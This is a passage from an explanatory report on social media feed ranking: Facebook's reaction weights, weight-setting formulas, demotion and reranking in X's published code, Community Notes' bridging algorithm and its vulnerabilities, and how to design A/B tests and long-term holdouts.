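One employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each of the five reactions to four likes. In 2019 staff proposed giving each emotion its own value, with some reactions worth one like or nothing. This required senior managers to accept that emotions could count differently, and they dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. In 2020 research found that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes each.

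Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and they were as active as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there was no trade-off. But they don't give the size of the effects or the design of the test, and Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round of changes.

Reason (2021), an American magazine, objected that "love" had carried the same extra weight as "angry" and that people used it far more, 11 billion times a week against 429 million. At five points each, "love" earned posts 55 billion points a week and "angry" about 2 billion, compared with 63 billion from ordinary likes. This is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. But totals across the platform don't show which posts ranked higher, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that Facebook's staff thought worst. The small total for "angry" may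 also explain why removing its weight reduced activity so little.

### How large a weight should be

Facebook chose its five-to-one ratio by reasoning about effort. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, offer a way to calculate one. In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed, and the best weights are those most likely to put the post the user values more highly first. Each signal has two relevant properties. Its value-faithfulness is how much more likely the user is to take that action on the better post than on the worse one. Its variance is how much the prediction would jump about if the platform had trained its model on a different sample of data. If errors in the different predictions are independent, then:

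**best weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance**

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.04, and survey answers have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.12. The ratios of faithfulness to variance are 10 and 5, so survey answers get half the weight of likes even though they better reflect what people value. A platform that wants to give surveys more weight should therefore collect more answers first, to make the predictions steadier.

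Milli, Pierson and Garg tried the formula on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They had no direct measure of value, so they assumed that a "love" reaction showed full value and rated every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They calculated weights from one month of 2017 data and used them to rank the next month's popular links. The resulting ranking had more user value than rankings that used Facebook's own weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. It also contained less misinformation and more links to reputable sites.

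No user saw these rankings, and a different definition of value might have produced different weights. Weights that do well overall can also reward a signal linked to harmful posts. This formula gave "wow" one of the two largest weights, although Facebook's staff had found that "wow" was more common on toxic posts and misinformation.

Without such estimates, designers can still compare the signals they have. Moehring and colleagues advise relying more on actions that are deliberate, take effort, and show a preference explicitly and unambiguously, unless research shows that a quicker signal predicts better.

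### Adding a term

If none of the existing predictions captures the objective, the platform has to add one. Suppose it predicts a survey score for each post (0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.7 for C) and gives it the weight w, with comments back at 10:

- **A:** 0.75 + 0.2w
- **B:** 0.45 + 0.5w
- **C:** 0.37 + 0.7w

The explainer passes the friend's news when w reaches 0.4 and ranks first once w passes 0.76. The angry post falls to last once w passes 1. The weight w is the number of points of engagement score the platform will give up for one point of survey score.

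A new term suits a quality that comes in degrees and that the platform is willing to trade against engagement. It never rules out a post, since one with enough predicted engagement can still rank highly. Some terms matter much more than others. When Facebook experimentally removed quality terms, the largest effects came from removing those for clickbait and for sites that exist to carry advertisements, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

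Each extra term also makes the others harder to notice. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, users built feeds by weighting human values. These feeds had a correlation of only 0.06 with the engagement ranking, where 1 means the same order. But the more values people adjusted, the harder they found it to tell their own feed from the ordinary one, until the difficulty levelled off.

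### Demotion

Demotion lowers an item's score or position without removing it. Usually a classifier flags the item and the platform multiplies its score by a number below 1. Halving the angry post's score for toxicity lowers it from 0.75 to 0.375 and moves the post to second, just ahead of the explainer at 0.37. Demotion suits a specific fault that a classifier can identify fairly reliably and for which the penalty should be proportional to the post's score.

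However, a post with a very high score can still rank high after its score is halved. Merrill and Oremus report that the average Facebook post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Facebook's usual demotion cut a score in half, which left such a post at the top of the feed. Bringing a billion below 300 would take 22 halvings. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. The remedy is to cap scores before applying demotions, or to limit how high a flagged post can appear.

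Multipliers may also combine in ways that nobody planned. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced a reply through the code that X published in 2025. The code multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 because the viewer did not follow its author and by another 0.75 because it was a reply, which left 56.25% of the original score. These are the defaults in the code, and X could set other values on its live service. If the angry post were such a reply, a toxicity penalty of one half would leave it with 28% of its score and rank it last. Any team that adds a multiplier should check what the existing ones do to the same posts.

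Negative scores need separate handling because a multiplier meant to demote a post would raise them, as when halving −2 gives −1. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X's August 2026 code gives it a score in a narrow band just above zero before applying the later multipliers, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

### What a weighted sum can't reach

A constraint is a condition that the finished feed must meet, whatever the scores are. Suppose the top post must have a survey score of at least 0.4. The angry post falls below that. Of the other two, the friend's news (B) has the higher predicted engagement, so it comes first.

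No value of w produces that result. B beats C only when w is below 0.4, and it beats A only when w is above 1. To see why, plot each post on a chart with its engagement score along the bottom and its survey score up the side:

| Post in the top place | Engagement score | Survey score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The trade-off curve consists of the options that no other option beats on both measures, and all three posts are on it. Ranking by a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler in from the top right corner of the chart until it touches a point, with w setting the ruler's tilt. Whatever the tilt, the ruler touches A or C first, because B lies in a dent behind the straight line between them. No value of w can therefore rank B first, and the same is true of any other option in a dent in the curve.

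Whether this matters depends on whether the aim concerns averages or individual cases. If the platform ranks A first in one of every three impressions and C first in the other two, it averages 0.50 for engagement and 0.53 for the survey, which beats B on both. Large platforms get much the same effect without trying, because a single weight puts an engaging post first for some users and a well-rated one first for others, and the average over millions of feeds lies close to the line.

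But each user sees one feed. A rule that the average survey score must reach 0.4 would still let the angry post keep 60% of the top places, and the explainer would get the rest. To ensure that nobody opens the app to a dangerous hoax, the platform needs a constraint on every feed, which lowers engagement by 0.30 points each time B replaces A.

A small prediction error can also change whether a post passes a threshold. A post scored at 0.39 fails while one at 0.41 passes, although survey predictions are far too imprecise to distinguish them. If every candidate fails, the software needs another rule for what to show. Constraints therefore suit minimum standards that the platform can measure well.

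### Variety and reserved places

Scoring posts one at a time can miss faults in the feed as a whole, such as repetition. Suppose another post about the same quarrel as A scores 0.70. The user then sees the quarrel twice before anything else. Reranking means reordering items after the platform's own ranking has scored them. A reranker that halves the score of a near-duplicate would cut the second post to 0.35 and move the friend's news into second place.

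X applies a subtler version of this to roughly its top 150 posts. It picks a set that balances high scores against variety, with the balance currently set at 0.65 on a scale from 0 (only variety counts) to 1 (only score counts). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* adds that X then puts the chosen posts back in order of their original scores, so variety affects which posts are chosen more than the order they appear in. This kind of reranking helps when a feed is repetitive but does little about quality, because angry posts on different subjects still count as varied.

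A reserved slot guarantees a place to an item from a separate list. X puts account suggestions in sixth place and any in-feed survey in twelfth. A platform could use the same method to reserve second place for the candidate with the best survey score, which in the example gives the order A, C, B. Reserved slots suit items that the ordinary ranking can't score fairly, such as a new author's first posts, and items that the platform wants people to see regardless of score. They take a fixed number of places from the ordinary ranking, so the platform can easily state what it gives up.

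Whoever fills the list then controls what appears in the reserved slots. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code included extra ways of finding posts and videos marked "evergreen", all switched off by default. They found nothing in the code on how a post qualifies. Publishing the positions of reserved slots is of limited use unless the company also publishes how it fills them.

### When other parts of the system cancel the change

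Signals overlap, so a post that loses points when one weight changes may keep its place through another signal. Suppose the platform cuts the comment weight to 1 but also adds 0.01 to the score for each predicted second of viewing time. People linger over arguments, and the model predicts 30 seconds on A, 10 on B and 15 on C. The scores become 0.51, 0.37 and 0.43, which puts A, the angry post, back on top. Tom's Guide makes the same point about X's new emphasis on reading time, since an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation.

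Facebook's reactions also overlapped with its other signals. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in 2021, in which articles with two standard deviations more angry reactions had 21% more reshares. A platform that stops counting anger but still rewards shares will therefore probably keep promoting some of the same articles. If the targeted term shrinks but the same posts stay on top, the reweighting has failed, and engineers can find the cause by listing how much each term contributes to those posts' scores.

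Overlap can also occur inside the prediction model, where it is harder to find. X's 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" subscribers by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those multipliers, but the model that predicts engagement still receives the author's subscription status. Bekavac and Mayer could not tell whether this raises or lowers subscribers' scores. Someone who removes an unwanted boost should check whether the model can relearn it from its inputs.

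A new weight won't help if earlier stages remove the good posts before scoring. In the 2025 code, X discarded every post older than 48 hours before scoring, so a three-day-old explainer would have gained nothing from a survey term. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that age limits in the August 2026 code vary with where the post comes from. A platform can test for this problem by rescoring old shortlists with a very large weight on the new term. If the top posts still rate poorly, the shortlists don't contain enough good posts, and the platform needs to change how it finds candidates.

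Classifier errors can fall mostly on one group. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* notes that members of minorities who post about racism, and repeat the words used against them, have reported that platforms mistook their posts for hate speech. A classifier trained on little text in a dialect may also label that dialect's ordinary expressions as insults. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in the majority dialect and 15% in a dialect that accounts for a tenth of all posts. The overall error rate is 6%, which looks acceptable and hides the problem. People who know the dialect need to check a sample of flagged posts so that the platform can compare error rates by group.

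Outsiders can't make that comparison if they don't know what the labels mean. X's 2025 code used labels from Grok for "slop", "spam" and "low quality" without defining them, and Bekavac and Mayer warn that language models carry political and social biases into such judgements. A label's name isn't much help either, as Bekavac and Mayer cite files from Muse, Meta's AI agent, in which a "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC and the New York Times.

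X's stricter filter for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow adds to such errors. Its 26 extra checks include spam classifiers designed to catch as much spam as possible, even if they wrongly flag more legitimate posts. These mistakes probably hurt authors with few followers most, because they depend on recommendations to reach an audience.

### Creators adapt to the score

Creators notice which posts do well and make more of them. In Milli, Pierson and Garg's model, a creator puts more effort into inflating a signal when its weight is higher and less when it's harder to fake. The two creators in the model end up making the same effort, so the order of their posts doesn't change. The user is no worse off, but the creators have wasted their work. They would do best under weights that favour signals that are hard to fake.

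That reassuring result for users depends on the model's assumptions that both creators face the same costs and that their efforts don't change the post's value. Neither assumption fits what happened on Facebook. After the company changed its ranking in 2018, political parties in the European Union told its researchers that they felt forced to post more negative content, and the researchers thought this was pushing parties towards more extreme policies. Jonah Peretti, then head of BuzzFeed, warned the company that it was encouraging people to produce divisive content. Iyer told Hendrix that publishers admitted to publishing things they weren't proud of. According to a 2019 report cited by Nieman Lab (2021), the angry reaction had come to dominate many Facebook pages, and Fox News drew almost twice as many angry reactions as any other publisher.

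Cruder methods inflate a post's engagement count without changing the post. Until 2020, a Facebook comment consisting of "yes" or a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Moehring and colleagues observe that retailers offer entry into prize draws in return for reshares. X has responded with labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies, but Mick, who found this in the code, could not confirm that the last switch needed to enable this is on.

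Publishing the weights makes it easier to adapt to them, a risk the Knight First Amendment Institute raised when Twitter released its formula in 2023. Mick's own posts turn each release into advice on what earns points. But secrecy offers limited protection. Facebook never published its weights, and the parties and publishers still worked out what it rewarded.

When creators adapt to the weights, a signal can become more common but less informative. If comments double but users who comment no longer give better survey ratings than users who don't, comments have become a poorer guide, and their weight should fall. Platforms can catch this by regularly recalculating value-faithfulness. It is harder to predict with an experiment, because a creator who changes style for one group of users usually changes it for everyone, including the control group.

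### Later tuning brings the old result back

A successful change can also disappear without anyone deciding to reverse it. Suppose the platform has cut the comment weight from 10 to 1, and another team later tests an increase to 1.5. Activity rises slightly and the change goes live. After a few more steps like this, the weight passes 2.5, a quarter of its original value, and the angry post is back at the top.

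Routine maintenance can have the same effect on a platform that, like X, gives rarer actions larger weights. If the platform lowers the weight on comments and people then comment less, an engineer who rescales every weight to match the new frequencies will raise the comment weight again.

Facebook often gave new features very high weights so that people would adopt them, and a live video could get up to 600 times the standard weight. An internal document said the weighting had helped several low-quality videos go viral extremely fast. After the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook hurriedly capped the weight at 60, as part of a set of safety measures that it had adopted before and then undone.

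Drift in the weights is hard to follow even when the numbers are public, because a penalty can rise, as X's for "not interested" apparently did, and still shrink relative to the weight on likes. The published code also doesn't always contain the values in use. The 2025 release set all 30 ranking weights it listed to zero, since X loads the real values while the system is running and can give different groups of users different ones. A team that wants its change to last should therefore record the outcome the change was meant to produce, such as the share of top places that go to posts with poor survey scores, and check every later change against that outcome.

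## Ranking by approval across divided groups

Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree with each other. Changing the weight on likes does not do this, because each like still counts the same whoever gives it. A post can therefore top the feed because one large group loves it, even if everyone else objects.

Ranking by approval across divided groups differs from showing people opposing views. A feed that shows opposing views may give Republicans posts that only Democrats like, and *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research in which such exposure increased polarisation. The method also differs from removing hostile posts, because a polite post can still please only one side, and from averaging everyone's votes, which lets the larger group decide.

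### A worked example

Suppose 80% of a platform's raters belong to group L and 20% to group R. The figures below are invented.

| Post | Approval in L | Approval in R | Average of all raters | Average of the two groups | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | **0.74** | 0.50 | **0.30** |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | **0.60** | 0.60 | **0.60** |
| 3 | 95% | 35% | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

The average of all raters puts Post 1 ahead of Post 2 because L casts four-fifths of the votes. Giving the groups equal weight puts Post 2 ahead of Post 1 but still leaves Post 3 on top. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two approval rates, also puts Post 2 ahead of Post 1. It moves Post 3 just behind Post 2, because high approval in L makes up for less of the low approval in R. It also gives a score of zero to any post that nobody in one group approves of, however popular the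 post is in the other.

Requiring a very large majority doesn't solve the problem. Twitter's first system for choosing fact-checking notes required 84% of ratings to be "helpful". If L made up 95% of raters, Post 1 would average 0.86 and pass.

### How Community Notes infers the groups

To use the geometric mean, a platform has to know which group each rater belongs to. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, infers people's viewpoints from their ratings instead. Volunteers write notes to add context to posts they think misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X then displays a note under the post if enough people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Twitter began testing the system in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Wojcik and colleagues, who worked there, describe the method that replaced the 84% rule:

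**predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)**

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, lists "somewhat helpful" as 0.5. The software starts with no information about anyone's politics. It adjusts all the terms until the predictions are as close as possible to the actual ratings, a technique called matrix factorization. People who like the same notes get similar viewpoint numbers, and people who regularly disagree get numbers with opposite signs.

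Suppose the first two posts in the table are notes, every L rater has a viewpoint of −1, every R rater has a viewpoint of +1, and the overall mean and the rater's leniency always add up to 0.5. Giving Note 1 a viewpoint of −0.4 raises the prediction for L to 0.9 and lowers the prediction for R to 0.1. This fully explains the note's ratings, so its helpfulness term is zero. Both groups gave Note 2 the same ratings, so its viewpoint must be zero, because any other value would raise one group's prediction and lower the other's. Its helpfulness term must then be 0.1 to predict 0.6 for both groups. The helpfulness term therefore measures the approval that viewpoint can't explain, and L's larger size doesn't raise it for Note 1.

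Often only one side has rated a note. If 90% of L raters approve and nobody in R has rated it, the software could attribute the extra 0.4 to either helpfulness or viewpoint. The fitting procedure penalises large values, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). It therefore attributes about 0.33 to viewpoint and 0.07 to helpfulness, so a note can't get a high score until people on the other side have approved it too.

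In the 2022 version, Twitter showed a note if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40 and classed it as unhelpful if the score was −0.08 or below. Notes in between stayed at "needs more ratings". With the invented numbers, a note would need approval averaging 90% across the two groups, and the penalties raise that requirement further. Note 2, with 60% approval in each group, would not be shown.

Twitter ran the calculation twice. After the first run, it dropped raters who matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes had done badly. This removed about half of all raters. In 2024, Community Notes' *Contributor Scores* described a similar filter that gives more influence to people with a good record. The filter keeps out careless raters, but it can also exclude people who were right when most others were wrong.

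### Coverage, delay and effect

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing Twitter users misleading tweets with or without notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note, and people who saw notes chosen by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans found the bridging notes more helpful than the alternatives by about 10 percentage points, and Democrats by about three.

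In a separate test on Twitter itself, people who saw notes were 25 to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who saw no notes. This shows that the notes worked, but not how much bridging contributed. The December comparison is better evidence about bridging, though it covered only 38 notes and Twitter's own staff ran it.

*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11.5% of 1.8 million notes reached the agreement needed for publication. Some of the others could never have been published, because X publishes only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors also write notes arguing that a post doesn't need one, and about 68% of the posts with notes had at least one of this kind.

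That doesn't account for the whole shortfall. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users never saw 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of 30,000 notes on health posts never left "needs more ratings" status.

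Published notes also arrive late. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report that they appear an average of 65.7 hours after the post. A study in Mohammadi's review reports an average of 15 hours, by which time a post has typically reached 80% of its audience. The figures may differ because the studies used different samples and because a few very late notes can raise an average substantially.

For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* reports a median of 10.4 hours before anyone writes a note and another 7.2 before raters reach a verdict. For the same kind of post, *Better with Experience* (2026) gives medians of 6.1 to 7.1 hours for the first stage and 6.4 to 7.3 for the second. Faster agreement among raters would therefore remove only about half the wait. In November 2025 X began piloting a new way to combine ratings, after critics complained that notes were too slow, according to *Community Notes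 Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

Once a note appears, reposts fall by nearly half, according to one of the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues review. But replies to the post show 13.2% more anger and 16% more moral outrage, so broad approval from a note's raters doesn't guarantee a calmer conversation once it is published.

Notes also don't seem to reduce how often corrected users later post misleading material. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 misleading posts that received published notes with 28,886 similar posts whose notes were never published, and found no detectable effect.

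### From notes to feeds

Community Notes applies bridging to the notes attached to posts, while the posts themselves are still ranked by engagement. Meta has adopted a similar system in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company looks for agreement between contributors who normally disagree, and it uses only their past ratings to identify them.

Sparkable, a non-profit social network, uses bridging to rank the posts themselves. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, it gives more visibility to posts that earn high ratings from users who have disagreed on other topics. The Institute also lists Dailymotion, a video platform that announced an "opinion-based" recommender in 2023. Dailymotion reorders its feed to include videos that express a strong or different opinion on subjects the user already enjoys. This is closer to showing opposing views than to bridging,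 since a video can qualify without approval from people who disagree with it. The Institute gives no results for either platform.

X has also run a pilot in which Community Notes contributors rated posts that had drawn early likes, to help identify those that people with different perspectives enjoy. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the ratings would not initially affect a post's reach but might later.

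Posts reach most of their audience within hours, so there is even less time to collect ratings for a feed than for a note. A platform can predict each group's approval from past ratings, much as it predicts survey answers. A cheaper method is to ask a language model how each group would respond and take the geometric mean of the two estimates. This scores every new post without raters.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one arm used a language model to pick out political and social posts that both the average Republican and the average Democrat would value. Another arm used classifiers for qualities such as compassion and curiosity. This is a less direct measure of approval across parties, since a compassionate post can still please only one side.

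A language model's mistakes about the less approving group can distort the ranking. If the model predicts that 40% of R approves of Post 1 when the true figure is 10%, the geometric mean doubles from 0.30 to 0.60 and Post 1 ties with Post 2. The average of all raters would rise only from 0.74 to 0.80. A platform using this method should regularly compare the predictions with answers from real members of each group, especially where predicted approval is low.

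### Does it reward blandness?

Critics worry that bridging will fill a feed with inoffensive posts that nobody needs. Whether it does depends partly on what the platform counts. A bland post that 30% of each group approves of scores 0.30, no better than Post 1. If the platform instead counted the share of readers who did not complain, the bland post could easily rank first. The platform should therefore count active approval.

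Subject matter is a harder problem than style. Wojcik and colleagues warned that their method needs some agreement between the sides and might, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial topics, but they reported seeing good notes on contentious political and health questions in practice. Later evidence gives more support to the warning. Research that Mohammadi and colleagues cite found that the more polarising the content, the less likely an accurate note was to earn "helpful" status.

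A feed can avoid some of this by comparing posts only with others of the same kind. In Stray's experiment, the arm that used a language model replaced posts about political or social issues with others about such issues. A platform that compared all posts with one another would probably show more posts about pets and fewer about politics.

### Can it bury a justified minority complaint?

Suppose R is a minority and a post documents a real injustice against it. If 90% of R and 10% of L approve, the post scores 0.30, half as much as Post 2. The average of all raters would give it 0.26, so bridging treats the complaint slightly better than majority voting does. But a majority's attack on the minority gets the same score if the approval rates are reversed. The formula uses only approval rates, so the score doesn't show whether one side rejected a post because it was unfair or because it was uncomfortable.

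For factual disputes, defenders can cite research in Mohammadi's review that found substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers. This is a good reason to trust the notes people see, but an accurate note still stays hidden if one side refuses to approve it. The same review describes Community Notes as resting on consensus rather than on established truth.

A low bridging score is therefore a reason not to promote a post to everyone, but a poor reason to demote it. When X withholds a note, the note's author loses a caption on a post, but a feed that ranked only by bridging would hide the post that makes the complaint. A platform can reduce this risk by making bridging one of several terms in its ranking score, or by reserving places in the feed for posts that matter greatly to a smaller group.

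### Who chooses the dividing line?

Suppose the platform divides the same raters into younger and older halves instead of L and R. Post 1 might win approval from 74% of each half, and Post 2 from 90% of the younger half and 30% of the older half. No rater has changed a vote, so the overall averages are still 0.74 and 0.60, but the geometric means are now 0.74 and 0.52, which puts Post 1 first again.

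Community Notes doesn't choose the groups by hand. Its software divides raters along whichever line best explains their ratings. In the 2022 American data, adding a second line reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. But a division that improves predictions only slightly across all notes can still matter a great deal on a few subjects.

X partly addressed this problem by fitting separate viewpoint lines for particular topics, as Community Notes' *Guide update for Topic Models* (2024) explains. The software assigns posts to a topic by looking for terms such as "Messi" or "Ronaldo" in their notes, then trains a classifier to find similar posts. A note that passes the general test can still fail if its helpfulness within the topic is below 0.25 or its viewpoint is further than 0.5 from zero. At launch, this check could only block notes, so it made the notes that appeared more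 reliable but somewhat reduced coverage.

The dividing line can also differ by country. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, listed country-level factors for Meta to consider before extending its notes beyond the United States. Anyone introducing bridging in a new place should first find out which divisions matter there, then check whether the inferred viewpoints match those divisions.

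### Can organised raters game it?

Bridging resists ordinary vote-stuffing well. Suppose the example has 1,000 raters, and 100 new accounts join L to approve Post 1. The post's geometric mean stays at 0.30. But if the same accounts pass as members of R, they raise R's approval to 40% and the geometric mean to 0.60. Votes in the smaller group have more influence, so faking them is more effective.

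*Gaming Consensus* (2026) demonstrates an attack of this general kind on matrix factorization, in which coordinated groups fabricate agreement between apparently opposed raters. The attack exploits the method itself, not a software bug. Such a system infers an account's viewpoint from its rating history, which people can deliberately make misleading. The study also estimates how much effort manipulation takes. X has since added defences.

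Suppressing a note is simpler, because one side can do it alone by withholding approval. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes an X user, Shadow of Ezra, who asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate a note on one of his posts as unhelpful. The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after it was proposed, and lost it after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the campaign caused the change, but this channel and one other made at least twenty more such appeals, according to the article.

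*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that bad raters could reduce how many of a targeted group's notes were published, and that the filter meant to remove such raters failed. A sudden fall in one group's publication rate could be a sign of an attack. But the software's estimate of a note's viewpoint may be too inaccurate to show which group is being targeted, so the platform needs another way to check notes' viewpoints.

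## Testing a ranking change

Rescoring invented posts shows how a new weight would reorder a feed, but not how people would respond. Platforms run A/B tests to measure the response. Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from platforms and universities.

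### The procedure in order

Suppose a team wants to cut the comment weight from 10 to 1, hoping that people will find their feeds more worthwhile.

1. Name the outcome. The team picks the measure that will decide whether the change worked, such as the average answer to a survey question about the feed. It also states the smallest improvement that would justify the change.
2. Set limits on harm to other outcomes. The team might accept a fall of up to 1% in daily users and a rise of up to 2% in reported posts.
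3. Randomise. Software assigns each user to a group by chance and keeps them there. If users could choose, people who dislike arguments would pick the calmer feed, and the team would be comparing two kinds of people.
4. Choose the duration. People often react to novelty, so one platform at the workshop ignores the first few days of data.
5. Fix the analysis in advance. If the team checks ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a useless change has a 40% chance of seeming to affect at least one.
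6. Decide by the rule set in steps 1 and 2.
7. Keep measuring. After the launch, the team keeps a holdout to see whether the effect lasts.

Stray and colleagues' experiment comparing five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit illustrates the fifth step. Its entry in the public trial registry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), listed ten primary outcomes the day before the intervention was due to start. The entry gives the wording of the survey questions and the subgroups the team would compare. It has an update from October, when the experiment was already running, so a careful reader would compare the versions.

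At the sixth step, a fall can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. Suppose daily users are down 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2% to +0.6%. This fall isn't significant, but a loss of more than 1% is still plausible, so the team needs more data before it can say that the change stays within its limit.

### How many users a test needs

For two groups of equal size, the usual calculation is:

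**users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²**

Here d is the smallest effect the team wants to detect, in standard deviations (SD). The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d.

| Smallest effect to detect (SD) | Users per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,270 |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 |

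A test needs about four times as many users to detect an effect half as large. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a plan for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations (SD). But ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as polarisation by less than 0.05 SD, so a group of that size would usually miss the effect. Stray and colleagues therefore committed in advance to pooling all five rankings and comparing them with one control group, which they made about twice as large as each ranking's group.

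Surveying users before the test also reduces the number needed, because much of the variation between users predates the test. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required number of users by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, the requirement falls from 17,400 users to about 6,270.

A test has to recruit extra participants because some will drop out. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 answered the last. If people drop out evenly across groups, the result is only less precise. But if the new ranking drives away more of the people who dislike it, the results from those who remain will make it look better than it is. Stray and colleagues checked for such a difference between groups and found none.

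### Why a short test can mislead

According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical test lasts three days to three months. Short tests usually get the direction right. Netflix re-examined 200 of its tests and found that the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of them. Workshop participants also thought that published accounts exaggerate how often effects reverse, because reversals make better stories.

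The exceptions matter here because they include changes to content quality. Facebook once cut notifications down to the relevant ones. People spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. An annoying notification may bring someone back today, but over time the person learns to ignore notifications or turns them off. The reverse happened when Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, worse. Users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

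Netflix's 95% figure is weak reassurance for someone reducing the weight on comments, because it comes from a different kind of service and extends only to two months. Teams also tend to stop tests when early results look bad, so they seldom learn which of those results would have recovered.

A short test can get the direction of an effect right but underestimate its size. Workshop participants said that a ranking change can take about a month to reach half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady proportional rate, a one-week test captures about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month test 88%. Detecting an effect at 28% of its final size takes about 13 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

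### Holdouts of a year or more

A holdout lasting a year gives slow effects time to appear. Moehring and colleagues want such holdouts to be compulsory and describe how to build one. The platform freezes the ranking for a random group of users and starts a new group each year. It records how many people in each group are still active after one, six and twelve months, and asks them about their experiences. The holdout should match the whole user base in age, region and level of activity. The platform should also add extra people from higher-risk groups, such as minors and the heaviest 1% of users, so it can analyse them separately.

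If engineers stop retraining the prediction models behind the old ranking, which the holdout group still sees, that ranking will deteriorate and the new one will look better by comparison. A company could let this happen on purpose.

This kind of holdout measures the total effect of a year's changes, so it can't isolate the effect of the new comment weight. To measure that, the team needs a second group that receives every update except the new weight. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms have run some single-feature tests for three months or longer.

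Long holdouts are much rarer than short ones. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found that a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but that most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. It doesn't say how many platforms it surveyed. Companies avoid long holdouts partly because they tie up users whom other teams want for their own tests and withhold improvements from those users.

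Small platforms may have too few users to detect a small change. Suppose 60% of users are still active after a year, and the team wants to detect a change of half a percentage point. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at that rate is 0.49, so the standardized effect size, d, is about 0.01 and each group needs about 150,000 users. A service with 200,000 users can't run that test. It can test a bigger change or use survey questions about specific experiences.

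### Stand-in metrics

A team that can't wait a year can look for a short-term measure that predicts the long-term outcome, which researchers call a surrogate. Analysts usually use records of past users to learn how behaviour in the first week relates to, say, activity six months later. They then predict six-month activity for everyone in a new one-week test and compare the average predictions for the two groups.

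*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind using early behaviour to predict later activity. The relationship between the two must be the same with and without the change, and it must be the same in the old records as in the new test. A permanent ranking change makes the first assumption less plausible, because it continues to affect users after the test week.

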